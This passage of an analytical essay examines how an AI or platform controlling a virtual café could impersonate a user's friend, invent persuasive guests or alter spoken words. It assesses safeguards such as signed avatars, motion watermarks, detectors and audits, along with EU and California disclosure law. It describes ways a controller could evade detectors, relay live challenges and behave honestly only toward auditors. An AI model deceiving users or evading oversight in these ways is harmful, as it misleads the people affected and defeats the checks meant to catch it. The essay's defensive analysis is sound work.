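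The controller could wake Alice from the illusion at intervals and ask again whether she wants to continue. Nozick's 1974 version of the machine had a break every two years. When Weijers tested it, 9% of the people who refused gave reasons such as how depressing it would be to come out every two years. The breaks would be worse for Alice, who would learn each time that Ben was dead. De Brigard's reversed story also suggests that people may prefer whichever life they are already living, so her decision to continue would be weak evidence that the arrangement was good for her.

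Alice might also ask, "Is it really you?" She earlier instructed the controller to lie if she did. People usually defend obeying such an instruction by analogy to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until they had passed the Sirens. But Ulysses knew about the arrangement the whole time, and it ended when the danger did, while Alice's could last for the rest of her life. If she asks sincerely, that seems like a good reason to treat her consent as withdrawn, even though she once asked the controller not to.

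Some philosophers worry that erasing enough memories would leave a different person from the one who consented. Forgetting a single conversation wouldn't do that, but Alice would also have to forget Ben's illness, his funeral and everyone who had offered her condolences.

If Alice were an uploaded mind, her consent would be even harder to trust. The controller could rewind her after each refusal and try different wording until she agreed. A genuine recording of her saying yes would prove very little unless someone outside the controller's reach knew how many times it had asked.

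Alice also can't consent for other people. If Sam, at the next table, knows that Ben is dead and tries to tell Alice he is sorry, the controller must block or change his words to keep its promise to her, and Sam never agreed to that. Alice's request would be easier to grant in a personal universe, where there would be no real Sam to silence, than in a café she shares with other people.

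## Technical safeguards and how they hold up

Most people who visit a virtual café have not asked to be deceived and may want protection from deception. Engineers have proposed many safeguards, each of which depends on some device, person or rule that the controller can't change. A safeguard can therefore stop a world's creator completely without stopping the company that runs the platform.

### A button that always leads out

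Alice can always take off her headset, but people who only want to leave one app usually press a button, and an attacker can exploit that. On Meta's Quest headsets, the home button is supposed to close the current app and return the user to the virtual room where she started.

According to *Inception Attacks*, the home button always takes the user out of an attacker's app if developer mode is off. If the mode is on, the attacker's script can catch the button's signal, cancel it and open a false copy of the interface. Apps can't run such scripts when the mode is off. The attacker could still put an "exit" button inside the app that leads to the false copy, but the real home button would get the user out.

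Quest owners who leave developer mode off therefore already have a protected exit. However, the Chicago team cites reports that millions of people have turned it on, and some software that companies use to manage their headsets requires it. A manufacturer could protect these people by wiring the button so that no app or script could intercept its signal.

Even then, the manufacturer's software would draw the room that the user sees when she presses the button, so a deceptive manufacturer could show her a false one. A switch that cut the power would avoid this problem, but so would taking off the headset.

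The team thinks regular restarts are the most practical hardware-based defence. A restart stops the attacker's app, but the app stays on the headset and can start again later. A full reset removes it, along with every other app the user has installed.

Alice can't use any of this to find out whether Ben is real. If the café's server is altering his voice, she could leave, come back and still hear the altered voice, so she has to reach him some other way.

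### A phone call on a fixed date

The fraud at Arup ended when the employee checked with head office. Alice can likewise check on Ben by phone or in person, but she has to do so carefully.

A user who wants to confirm by phone that she has been talking to her friend Ben needs a number that she got outside the virtual world. If Ben reads out his new number in a virtual café, the AI that controls the café can change the digits she hears and have its imitation of him answer the call. The phone service should also belong to a different company from the virtual world. WhatsApp would be a poor way to verify someone she meets in Horizon Worlds, because Meta owns both.

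Alice also has to ask about the details of a conversation, because if the controller has given each friend an imitation of the other, both will say they enjoy their Thursdays. She should ask Ben what he told her about the flat and compare his answer with what she heard.

Calling on a fixed date is better than waiting until something seems wrong. Only one of the 27 people in the false interface became suspicious, so a check that depends on suspicion will rarely happen. If the friends compare notes on the first of every month, a replacement that starts at a random time will last about two weeks on average, and a month at most. Without the calls, it could last for years. The imitation of Ben might say that his phone is broken, but that would give Alice a reason to visit him.

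A monthly call works against any controller, including an AI with the platform company's access, as long as the controller can't also reach the telephones. It doesn't work for Clara, because any number she gives Alice would lead back to the controller. Alice could still invite her to lunch in person, and repeated excuses would be a reason for suspicion. If Alice were uploaded, the controller could reach any telephone she had.

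### Signed avatars

Phoning everyone to confirm who they are would be tedious, so some engineers want the avatar itself to carry proof of who is using it. The framework by Yang and colleagues checks the player's iris and also has the player sign the avatar.

The method uses a kind of digital seal, which the identity provider approves once. Ben can then put new avatars and iris samples under the same seal without going back to the provider. The seal is a number, *h*, and Ben's private key is another number, *x*. For each new avatar, software condenses the avatar's data into a number, *m*, and Ben calculates (*h*/*m*)^*x*. Anyone can use his public key to check that the result fits *h* and *m*. The arithmetic uses a number system in which nobody can feasibly work out *x* from the public key, so only Ben can produce the result.

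This stops a stranger who walks into the café with a copy of Ben's face, if Alice's software checks the signature. It would not stop the conversation hijacking on Roblox and VRChat, because the signature covers the avatar and the iris sample but not what Ben says.

It also reduces privacy. The provider publishes Ben's identity token, which includes his iris template, on a blockchain (a shared public record) so that anyone can check it. Ben cannot change his iris the way he could change a stolen password. He also sends a processed iris sample to whoever challenges him, so Clara could collect samples from every guest in the café.

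*Self-Sovereign Identity for Trust and Interoperability in the Metaverse* (Ghirmai, Mebrahtom and colleagues, 2023) proposes that users hold their own identity data, so that no company can take it away. Each user would have a pair of keys and a token that nobody can transfer to another account. A virtual gallery could then recognise a returning visitor, and a mediator trusted by both sides could confirm that the visitor is over 18. Two people who meet could exchange public keys to set up an encrypted conversation.

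Alice and Ben should exchange these keys in person, so that no man in the middle can interfere, and keep them on trusted endpoints. The token would show that this week's Clara has the same account as last week's, but little else about her. A program could also keep the same account from week to week.

*Codec avatars* are photorealistic digital doubles of real people, which a headset animates by reading the wearer's face. *Universal Facial Encoding of Codec Avatars from VR Headsets* (2024) suggests comparing the wearer's face with the avatar's, which would prevent a thief who had Ben's headset from using his double. The comparison wouldn't work for a cartoon avatar, which doesn't look like its owner. The paper also suggests notifying people whenever someone uses their avatar, which would alert Ben if a thief or a hacker were impersonating him. But the platform company would presumably send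 the notices, and it could leave out the ones about its own imitation of Ben.

### Proof that a human holds the account

Alice has never met Clara outside the café, so she might settle for proof that Clara is human, which a personhood credential is meant to provide. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted issuer give each person at most one. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing whose it is. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites can't combine their records, but nobody can use one credential to open a thousand accounts on the same site. World, a project that scans people's irises with a device called the Orb, issues a similar proof.

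The design gives Douceur's trusted authority a way to protect privacy. It also has the same weakness as that authority, because an issuer that makes mistakes or takes bribes can create any number of false people. Even honest issuers can't stop holders from lending their credentials to someone else.

Suppose people will rent out a credential for $20 a month. A controller that wants six invented guests to talk Alice into selling her flat would have to spend $120, a tiny fraction of the flat's price. Replacing five friends for each of a million users would take five million credentials and cost $100 million a month. Credentials therefore make mass deception expensive but do little to protect one person whom somebody has a reason to target.

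An anonymous credential does even less against replacement. *MoSign* (Che, Carr and colleagues, 2026) explains that it shows only that whoever opened the session holds a valid credential. It doesn't cover what travels over the connection afterwards. When the controller replaces Ben, he and Alice have both logged in with valid credentials. The checks are correct, but each friend still spends the evening with an imitation of the other.

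*Towards Zero-trust Security for the Metaverse* (2023) warns that man-in-the-middle attacks are a serious risk for any system that checks identity only once. It recommends checking continuously, using the user's physical characteristics.

The platform could also falsify the result of a credential check when showing it to Alice. If its software can draw a "human" badge above Clara's head, it can draw the same badge above a program. Alice would have to check the credential on her own device, one that the platform company doesn't control.

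### Recognising Ben by his movements

A continuous check needs something Ben produces all evening, and his movements are an obvious candidate. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used data from 55,541 players to show how recognisable people's movements are.

The players had shared more than 2.6 million recordings of themselves playing Beat Saber, a game in which people slice approaching blocks in time to music. The researchers trained software on five minutes of movement from each player. It picked the right player out of all 55,541 in 94.33% of cases from 100 seconds of new movement, and in 73.20% from ten seconds. The new movement came from different sessions, so the software could not identify players just by where in a room they had been standing.

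People are much worse at this. In a 1977 experiment the researchers mention, people saw only the movement of eight markers on a friend's body and named the friend correctly 38% of the time. There were six participants, so guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. Software might therefore notice a change in how Ben moves that Alice would miss.

But Beat Saber suits this method unusually well, because everyone responds to the same blocks. Che and colleagues note that identification is reliable within one application but weak across applications. To recognise Ben in the café, the software would need examples of him sitting and talking there, recorded when it was certainly him.

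Nair and colleagues' software also had a different task. It had to decide which of the known players it was watching, so it did not need the option of answering "none of them". None of the players was trying to pass for someone else. A controller imitating Ben would be, and it has recordings of every Thursday. It could replay the way he nodded and shifted in his chair last spring while a program supplied his voice. The movement would be Ben's own, so software that recognises his movement should accept it.

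The 100-second result had an error rate of 5.67%. If the software failed to recognise the real Ben at that rate in weekly tests, it would raise about three false alarms a year.

Other research shows that software can generate movement that convincingly appears to belong to a new person. To give researchers more data, Wang (2026), in *Generating Synthetic Behavioral Populations from XR Motion*, averaged the movements of pairs of people who had assembled virtual construction toys, and made 100 artificial movers. Software identified the right mover in a mixed group of 100 real and artificial movers 92% of the time in one assembly task and 91% in the other, compared with 93% and 94% in a group of 100 real people. The software rarely mistook an artificial mover for one of the two people whose movements had been averaged to make it.

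In a café full of invented people, checking whether several guests move the same way might expose a crude controller, but a better controller could give Clara and each of her friends a distinct way of moving. Wang didn't test whether people find the movement natural, or whether the same method could copy a particular person.

Tools for hiding a person's identity come closer to copying one. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes software that transfers a person's movements to a body with different proportions, which removes one of the strongest clues to who they are. It cites an earlier method, Pantomime, that reportedly reduced identification accuracy to 10%, and evidence that fooling one identification program may not fool another. *GaitProtector* (2026) uses impersonation to hide a person's way of walking. Software that can make Ben move like a stranger may also be able to make a program move like Ben,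 though hiding is easier because any wrong identification is enough.

An attacker can also make the real Ben fail the test. Jiang and colleagues used ultrasound on handheld controllers. They also fed disturbed sensor data from 50 recorded movements into a program that reconstructs a whole avatar from the tracked head and hands, and all 50 reconstructions contained errors. Such an attack could trigger so many false alarms that Alice would turn the check off, even though it doesn't imitate anyone.

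### The privacy cost of recognition

To recognise Ben, somebody has to keep a record of how he moves. Che and colleagues report that researchers have inferred more than 40 private characteristics from movement in VR, including some about health. In *SoK: Motion Data Privacy in Extended Reality* (2026), Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues reviewed 134 papers on these risks. They point out that the maker of the device or the platform receives the movement data before any privacy software can change it, and may also decide whether such software runs.

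The platform company would therefore be best placed both to recognise Ben by his movements and to forge them. Ben can use software that disguises how he moves so that strangers can't recognise him, but this also stops Alice's check from working.

Che and colleagues designed MoSign to solve this conflict. Ben's software hides a secret code in his avatar's movements, which only someone with the right key can read. Suppose he and Alice agree on a key in her kitchen. In the café, her software sends his a random challenge. His software uses the key, the challenge and the time to calculate a 30-digit binary code, then lengthens it to 63 digits so that the message can survive some errors. It then redraws his movements with slight differences in style that carry the code. Her software has the same key, so it can calculate the expected code and check his movements for it. The code changes every ten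 seconds, so an old recording will fail the check.

MoSign's coded movements look ordinary to anyone without the key. A program for detecting whether movements carried a code scored 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. In tests on recorded movement, MoSign accepted every legitimate user under most conditions, with a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000. It also worked after software had disguised the user's identity. The code was harder to read from a video of the avatar, with about 81% of the digits read correctly.

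A controller that carries the data between the friends could destroy the code, but it could not forge one without the key. Checking the code is better than recognising Ben by his habits, which aren't secret.

However, the software has to process a whole ten-second period before it can send any of it. If Alice asked Ben whether she should sell, she would have to wait at least ten seconds to see him shake his head. That delay might be acceptable for an occasional test, but not for a whole conversation.

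The code also covers only movement, so a controller could deliver Ben's genuine gestures with the code intact and replace his voice. And since Alice's software has the same key as Ben's, a controller that takes over either headset can forge the code. Che and colleagues chose a shared key to protect Ben's privacy, because it means Alice can't prove to anyone else that she was talking to him. They also acknowledge that a relay attack can work during the short time a code is valid.

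### Detectors and live challenges

Deepfake detectors are programs trained on genuine and artificial recordings to tell the two apart. They make sense for video calls, where an honest caller's face is filmed and an impostor's is generated. In a virtual world, an honest person's face is also computer-generated, so correctly detecting an artificial face would not show whether the person was an impostor.

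A more useful program would work out who is controlling the avatar, which researchers call avatar fingerprinting. *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (2026) proposes doing this from the small changes of expression between consecutive video frames. The avatar has to reproduce those changes, but many headsets don't track the face, and a cartoon avatar may show only a smile or a frown. A controller with recordings of Ben's expressions could also replay them, as it could with his other movements.

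Detecting artificial voices is more promising, because the real Ben's voice is still a recording of a human being. But platforms compress and process everyone's speech, which could hide the traces of an artificial voice or make a real one seem artificial.

A detector that runs all evening also has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it checks Ben's voice once a minute for two hours and wrongly raises the alarm in 1% of checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%. Alice could set the program to warn her only after ten alarms, which would prevent nearly all the false warnings. But the controller could then change one sentence without triggering a warning, so a detector set this way is better at catching replacement than alteration.

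If the detector is publicly available, the controller can run it on several versions of each sentence and send Alice only one that passes.

Alice can test the other person herself instead of relying on software. On a video call, people sometimes ask a suspicious caller to turn sideways or pass a hand in front of their face, because this can cause visible errors in a fake face laid over the caller's own. An avatar is a complete three-dimensional figure, so it can turn sideways without such errors. Alice could instead ask Ben to whisper or sing, which an imitation trained on ordinary conversation might do badly.

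Such tests are most useful against an impostor who cannot reach the real person. The criminals who imitated Arup's managers could not have asked the real chief financial officer to sing. The AI that controls the café can use its imitation of Alice to ask Ben to sing, then pass his song on to the real Alice.

### Limits on world creators

The platform company can restrict what world creators do. Mengascini and colleagues considered several ways of doing this and had doubts about all of them.

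A platform could make creators prove their identity with a government document, as some app stores do. VRChat already requires people to be active for a while before they can publish a public world, but the researchers didn't think this would keep out a determined attacker. Stricter checks would make attackers easier to trace but would also discourage honest creators, and these platforms grow by making creation easy.

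Reviewers could examine a world's code as well as its pictures, but the components of an attack also appear in harmless worlds. A script that makes one person's voice inaudible to another could belong to a hijacking or to a game about ghosts. Reviewers also can't tell from the code everything that visitors will see and hear as they move around, and if they run the world, they can try only a tiny share of the possible situations.

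Warnings could tell visitors what a creator is doing, but in the researchers' tests they worked poorly on the two platforms that promised them. Frame asked for a visitor's consent before giving the creator their email address, but the researchers found another way to get the address without triggering the request. Horizon Worlds told creators that visitors would receive a warning if a world could control their movements. The researchers never saw one, and they could also move people without the movement setting by putting a moving platform under their feet. More warnings might not help much, because harmless worlds would also trigger them and people would learn to dismiss them.

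Visitors can already mute and block other visitors, but not a world's scripts. If Alice blocked the café's owner, the script that replaced Ben's voice would keep running.

People seem to expect a visible sign of interference. Mengascini and colleagues cite research in which users accepted that an administrator could bypass privacy features, but expected to be able to tell when it happened. Zoom works roughly this way, since a host can enter a breakout room but appears there as a participant. A virtual world could display an icon whenever a script changed how Alice hears Ben. The platform, not the world's creator, would have to control that icon, because creators on Roblox can fake the icon that shows who is speaking.

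The researchers' most far-reaching suggestion is a set of rules that no creator can override. Their own experiments provide good evidence for it, since conversation hijacking failed on the three platforms that tie each voice to the speaker's avatar. Such a rule protects Alice even if she doesn't notice anything wrong.

Rules that block only one method are easier to get around. Horizon Worlds doesn't allow scripts to send data to the internet, so the researchers displayed visitors' names on a board in a hidden room and used software to read them off the screen. A rule should therefore forbid the result, such as Alice hearing a stranger's voice from Ben's avatar. Creators would lose some freedom, since a theatre group, for instance, could no longer dub its actors.

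### Limits on intruders

*Inception Attacks* proposes defences for people whose headset an intruder has reached. The headset could refuse to run any app without a valid certificate from a known developer, and it could check which program is trying to open another. App stores could look for apps that behave strangely on exit or contain a copy of the home room. The Chicago team expects these measures to make attacks harder but not impossible, since attackers sometimes obtain certificates or get around the checks.

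A separate protected chip could also check the operating system every time the headset starts. The team considers this very effective but too costly and complex to be practical for headsets at present.

If the attack is already running, the headset might detect it. The attacker's script closes the real home room as soon as it opens, so a home room that repeatedly appears for only an instant is a warning sign. The attacker can avoid detection by letting the user return to the real home room some of the time. Monitoring the processor for unusual activity is less promising, because normal use varies so much.

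A user could also check a list of the apps that have actually run. If she remembers opening VRChat and the list shows a program she has never heard of, something is wrong. This is simple, but she has to check the list and remember what she opened. The team also suggests redecorating the virtual home room often so that the attacker's copy goes out of date. They doubt that users would reliably notice the outdated copy, given how many people in their study blamed the differences on ordinary faults.

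All these measures depend on the headset's manufacturer being honest. If the manufacturer itself replaces Ben, its software has a valid certificate and appears on the list under its usual name.

### Auditing the platform

Someone outside the platform company would have to check what it does. An auditor could read the server's code, but the company might later run a different program. Attested hardware could help by producing a signed statement of which program is running, if the auditor can check that statement on separate equipment.

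Visiting the café as a customer is not enough either, because a controller that knew which visitors were auditors could treat them honestly and continue deceiving everyone else. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test.

A better audit would compare what real users send with what their friends receive. Suppose the company has replaced someone in one out of every 100 pairs of friends. If the auditor picks 300 pairs at random, the chance of finding at least one replacement is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But if the controller is deceiving only Alice and Ben, and the café has a million pairs of friends, the chance that the auditor picks them is 0.03%.

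Compression and other routine processing also alter the raw data, so the auditor should compare words and gestures instead. If the company makes the headsets, the auditor needs recordings from other devices.

Alice and Ben could carry out an audit with two ordinary sound recorders. Ben's lies on his desk and records what he says, while Alice's lies next to her headset's loudspeaker and records what she hears. Once a month they meet for lunch and compare a few minutes of the recordings. Any replacement or change of wording in those minutes will be obvious, and neither friend has to remember what the other said. The method doesn't cover gestures, and it works only if the controller doesn't know which minutes they will choose.

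Ibragimov and colleagues see accountability as the main restraint on device makers and platforms, because these companies are identifiable and can be sued. Their employees can also talk to auditors or journalists. An AI that ran the platform without staff would remove that source of information, making recordings from outside the platform more important.

The table assumes that people use each safeguard carefully. An AI belongs in the column that matches its access, so one that only runs characters in somebody's world is no harder to stop than the world's creator. The last column shows which protections remain when the platform itself is deceiving people.

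| Safeguard | Intruder on a headset | World creator | Platform company, or an AI with its access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected home button | Works if developer mode is off | Works | Fails if the company also controls the headset |
| Regular calls or meetings outside | Works | Works | Works for friends with a life outside the world, if the company can't reach the phones |
| Signed avatar | Fails if the intruder can use the key | Stops a copied avatar, not a replaced voice | Fails if the company controls the software that checks it |
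| Encrypted speech, with keys exchanged in person | Fails on the intruder's headset | Works | Works only if the company controls neither friend's device |
| Personhood credential | Doesn't stop replacement | Makes invented crowds more expensive | Same, if an independent device checks it |
| Recognition by movement | May notice a crude imitation | May notice a crude imitation | Fails, because the company has the recordings |
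| Code hidden in movement | Fails on the intruder's headset | Protects gestures, not speech | Same, if both headsets are independent |
| Detectors and live challenges | May catch an impostor who can't reach the real person | May catch a poor imitation | Weak, because the company can relay the challenge |
| App certificates and checks | Makes the attack harder | No effect | No effect |
| Rules that creators can't override | No effect | Stops conversation hijacking | No effect, because the company makes the rules |
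| Independent audit | Unlikely to find one victim | Can find a world that deceives many visitors | Can find widespread deception, but probably not a single victim |
| Friends' own sound recorders | Works for speech | Works for speech | Works for speech, if the friends compare recordings outside |

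## Laws, platform rules and proposed rights

When technical safeguards fail to stop a platform company, governments can still threaten it with fines and lawsuits. Some governments now require companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. These rules deal fairly well with an invented person like Clara, but less well with an imitation of Ben. A company that changed only a few of Ben's words might not break some of these rules.

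### Telling people that Clara is an AI

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, gives providers and deployers separate duties. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. If the company that runs the café also supplies Clara, it is her provider, and it must design her so that Alice learns she is talking to an AI no later than their first conversation. Moving the company's headquarters abroad wouldn't exempt it from these duties, because they also apply to foreign providers if people in the EU use their systems' output, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains.

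The company doesn't have to disclose what would already be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission explained how it interprets this exception in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026). Characters in a single-player video game can qualify, since no other person could be there. Realistic avatars and human-sounding voices in virtual reality generally don't, because the exception only covers cases where an average user would have almost no doubt. Clara sits in a café where other guests are people, so the company would have to disclose that she is an AI. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

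The Commission's reasoning also answers Papaya's argument in court that players expect bots. People may know that AI characters exist and still be unable to tell which ones they are. The rule might still not cover Papaya's bots, because they were only scores and customers couldn't talk to them.

A notice that people can easily miss isn't enough. The European Commission rules out relying only on terms of service, documentation, a hidden watermark or a general statement that a website uses AI. JDI's small "v" inside a "C" would presumably fail this standard, as would a help page like Meta's if it were the only notice. One prominent label or spoken announcement is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people may become attached to an AI, where the setting is immersive, or where the AI gives financial advice. All three conditions apply when Clara tells Alice to sell her flat.

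Reminders can also become so common that people stop noticing them, which the Commission calls "banner blindness". A badge above Clara's head would show Alice that Clara is artificial, but not that the same company controls the six other guests who agree with her. The guidelines partly deal with this through a request that AI agents disclose whom they are acting for. If Alice knew that all seven worked for the company, she could treat their advice as one opinion.

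An AI must also say that it is an AI when someone asks what it is. In one case, Alice asked the controller to imitate Ben after his death and to lie if she ever questioned it. A provider that followed her instruction would probably break this rule, because Article 50 has no exception for people who have asked to be deceived.

Article 50 has an exception for the police, who can use an undercover AI to investigate crimes if a law authorises it, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. A separate exclusion covers AI systems made and used only for scientific research. The European Commission gives the example of researchers who test whether people can tell a talking AI from a human. An experiment like the one on Reddit might therefore fall outside Article 50 if its system served no other purpose, although the researchers would still have to follow ethical and data protection rules.

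Platforms can set stricter rules for their creators. Epic Games bans intimate companions, even if the creator labels them. Meta's help page warns people about AI characters but doesn't show them which avatar to doubt. Neither policy restrains the company that wrote it, because the company can change it.

### Labelling an imitation of Ben

The duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI also covers an imitation of Ben, since Alice would be talking to a program. Deployers must also label deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, things or events and falsely appear authentic. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, so a realistic Clara may count as a deepfake too.

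If Ben's avatar is a cartoon fox, the avatar alone might not be a deepfake, because nobody would mistake it for his real body. His cloned voice probably would be, because the Commission's examples include the cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters. Copying a voice for a fictional character, as Fortnite did for its talking Darth Vader, isn't a deepfake if nobody is misled about who is speaking.

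A company that called the café a game would have a weak case for claiming the lighter rule for artistic and fictional works. The rule applies only if the fiction is evident to the audience, and Alice thinks she is having a real conversation with her friend. Even under that rule, the deployer must disclose the deepfake, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil people's enjoyment.

The deepfake rule has a larger gap for amateurs. Someone who imitates Ben for purely personal reasons doesn't have to label the imitation, even if they share it on social media. A world creator who regularly earns money from the café counts as a professional and must label the imitation. The provider of the AI tool keeps its own duties in both cases. A platform that merely carries someone else's deepfake isn't a deployer, although the Commission encourages it to preserve the label.

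Even a perfect label wouldn't solve Alice's problem. The company could mark the imitation "AI version of Ben" and still block the real Ben, who would be sitting in his own copy of the café. Alice would know that she wasn't talking to him, but she might think he was busy and had sent a program instead. The company's duty is only to disclose that the content is artificial, not what has happened to the person it imitates.

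Other laws may cover that conduct. The European Commission stresses that obeying Article 50 doesn't make a practice lawful. If Ben is alive, anyone who uses his voice professionally also needs a legal basis under data protection law. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. That ban might cover persuading Alice to sell her home at a loss. It would be harder to apply to forty pleasant years with the imitation, because the company's lawyers could argue, as a hedonist would, that she had lost nothing.

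### One changed word

The rules are least certain when Ben is still at the table. Suppose he says, "I wouldn't sell it," and an AI removes the "n't". The company might argue that Alice isn't interacting directly with an AI system, because she is talking with Ben. The European Commission excludes tools that help a person communicate, such as automatic translation. But it expects disclosure of AI-generated replies that no person has properly reviewed and sent, and Ben never approved the sentence Alice heard. A court could reasonably decide either way.

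A second duty, which fits this case better, requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read, and to make a detector available to people who encounter the output. The duty covers creating realistic speech in a particular person's voice, but not correcting grammar, reducing noise or translating text, because those edits don't substantially change the meaning. If a voice clone is used to change Ben's "wouldn't" to "would", the altered audio should therefore contain a mark.

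To find the mark, Alice would have to suspect something and run the detector on a device other than the company's headset. A recorder beside the loudspeaker might work, if the mark survived being played aloud and recorded again. If the company left the mark out, the detector would find nothing.

Gestures are harder to cover, because Ben's nod reaches Alice's headset as a stream of coordinates. Article 50 applies to artificial sound, images, video and text. The Commission counts virtual reality as video, but it doesn't require marks on some digital components, such as the three-dimensional mesh of an object. It also excludes simple data processing and gives a rendered frame as an example. If an AI invents the coordinates for a nod and ordinary software draws it, the company could argue that the coordinates aren't video and that no AI was used to draw the nod. The Commission's focus on the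 final output suggests that this argument should fail, but the guidelines don't discuss such a case.

Live content can also be exempt from the marking duty if it disappears immediately, marking it isn't technically feasible, and the people who experience it know that an AI made or altered it. A company couldn't use this exemption to change Ben's words secretly, because Alice wouldn't know that an AI had altered them.

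All of these duties also apply only when AI is used. The Chicago team changed a VRChat conversation by playing prepared recordings, which a controller could do with ordinary audio software. The deception would be the same, but Article 50 probably wouldn't apply. The European Commission points out that another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers false images and sound however they were made. But the relevant provision applies only to very large platforms and search engines, and it lists marking such content as one of several possible ways to reduce risks.

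### California's narrower rules

California has had a law on undisclosed bots since 2019. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) describes a bot as an automated account that acts entirely or almost entirely without a person. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to mislead someone about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying or selling goods or services, or to influence their vote.

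This law therefore lets Clara pretend to be human if she only keeps Alice company. Her advice about the flat is a borderline case, because a home isn't obviously "goods or services" but the estate agent's work is a service. Ben's altered words fall outside the law because he is still operating his own account. According to Akin Gump, the law also exempts service providers of online platforms, so it could be harder to use against the company that owns the café. A bill to amend the law stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

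The California Legislature's newer law, *Companion chatbots* (2025), also known as SB 243, covers AI systems that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking such a system was human, its operator must clearly say that it isn't, even when no sale or vote is involved. Clara fits the law's description of a companion chatbot, and an imitation of Ben probably does too. A program that only changes Ben's words doesn't fit it, because the program isn't anyone's companion.

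The law exempts video-game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health. A shopkeeper who talks only about swords would be exempt. Clara talks about Alice's flat, so calling the café a game wouldn't exempt her.

Late amendments weakened the bill. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the amendments dropped the three-hourly reminders for users not known to be minors and replaced outside audits with the companies' own reports. Some supporters abandoned the bill after these and other changes. The reminders might have helped Alice, who could forget a notice she saw once, five years ago.

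California has since strengthened its rules for children. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 in September 2026. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators must by default turn off a companion chatbot's lasting memory for children, with some exceptions from the age of 16, and limit children's use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Parents can change these settings.

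The memory rule would hinder replacement as well as attachment, because an imitation of a child's friend that had forgotten last week's game would be easy to suspect. The requirements take effect in July 2027 and independent audits begin in 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children’s Online Privacy Laws*. Adults like Alice get these protections only if an operator chooses to treat all its users as children rather than check their ages.

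New York passed its own law on AI companions in 2025. Its definition of a companion refers to remembering a user's history and starting conversations unprompted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. California's definition mentions neither, so it is slightly broader. The difference wouldn't help a controller much in Clara's case, because she remembers last week's conversation and often speaks first.

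| Rule | Clara | Imitation of Ben | Ben's altered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty to tell people they are talking to an AI | Applies unless obvious | Applies | Unclear |
| EU duty to mark AI output | Applies to an AI-generated voice | Applies to a cloned voice | Applies if an AI changes the meaning; gestures unclear |
| EU duty to label deepfakes | Applies to a realistic voice or avatar, if the use is professional | Applies to a cloned voice, if the use is professional | Probably applies to speech, if the use is professional |
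| California bot law | Only for a sale or a vote | Only for a sale or a vote | Doesn't apply |
| California companion-chatbot law | Applies if she would mislead a reasonable person | Probably applies | Doesn't apply |

### Who would find out

In Europe, national authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Commission says its AI Office is responsible in some cases, such as when one company provides both an AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on, or when a very large platform includes the system. Anyone can complain to an authority, and authorities can investigate on their own initiative. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for the previous year, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

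A fine of that size may not be enough to deter a large company. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion makes an extra €100 million in profit each year for four years by filling its worlds with undisclosed companions. The maximum fine would be €300 million, so the company would keep €100 million of the extra profit even if it were certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught were one in two, the expected fine would be at most €150 million. Authorities could also use other laws, and courts can take much more, as the judgment against Papaya shows.

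In California, Alice could sue under SB 243 if she had suffered an actual injury. She could recover the greater of her losses or $1,000 per violation, plus her lawyer's fees. The law doesn't specify how to count violations in a long friendship. If each Thursday without disclosure counted separately, she could claim $260,000 for five years, but if the whole deception counted as one violation, the minimum would be $1,000.

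However, Alice can't complain about a deception she hasn't noticed. The disclosure laws work best when companies intend to obey them. If an honest company labels Clara, Alice doesn't need to detect anything. But a dishonest company will leave off the label, and since real people don't have labels either, Alice can't learn anything from its absence. Disclosure could even make an unlabeled Clara more convincing, if Alice assumes that every guest without a label must be human.

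The EU's voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content, published in June 2026, doesn't remove this difficulty. The European Commission and its AI Board judged the code adequate. Companies that sign can use it to show how they comply, and regulators will concentrate on whether they have followed it. But Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that signing isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The code also doesn't cover the basic duty to tell people they are talking to an AI. Providers of generative systems that were already on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to comply with the marking duty.

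Regulators would therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's honesty, such as outside recordings, an employee's testimony or a surprise audit. The independent audits in Adam's Law partly meet this need, but they cover child safety. An auditor who checked a companion's memory settings might not discover that the server had stopped delivering a friend's voice.

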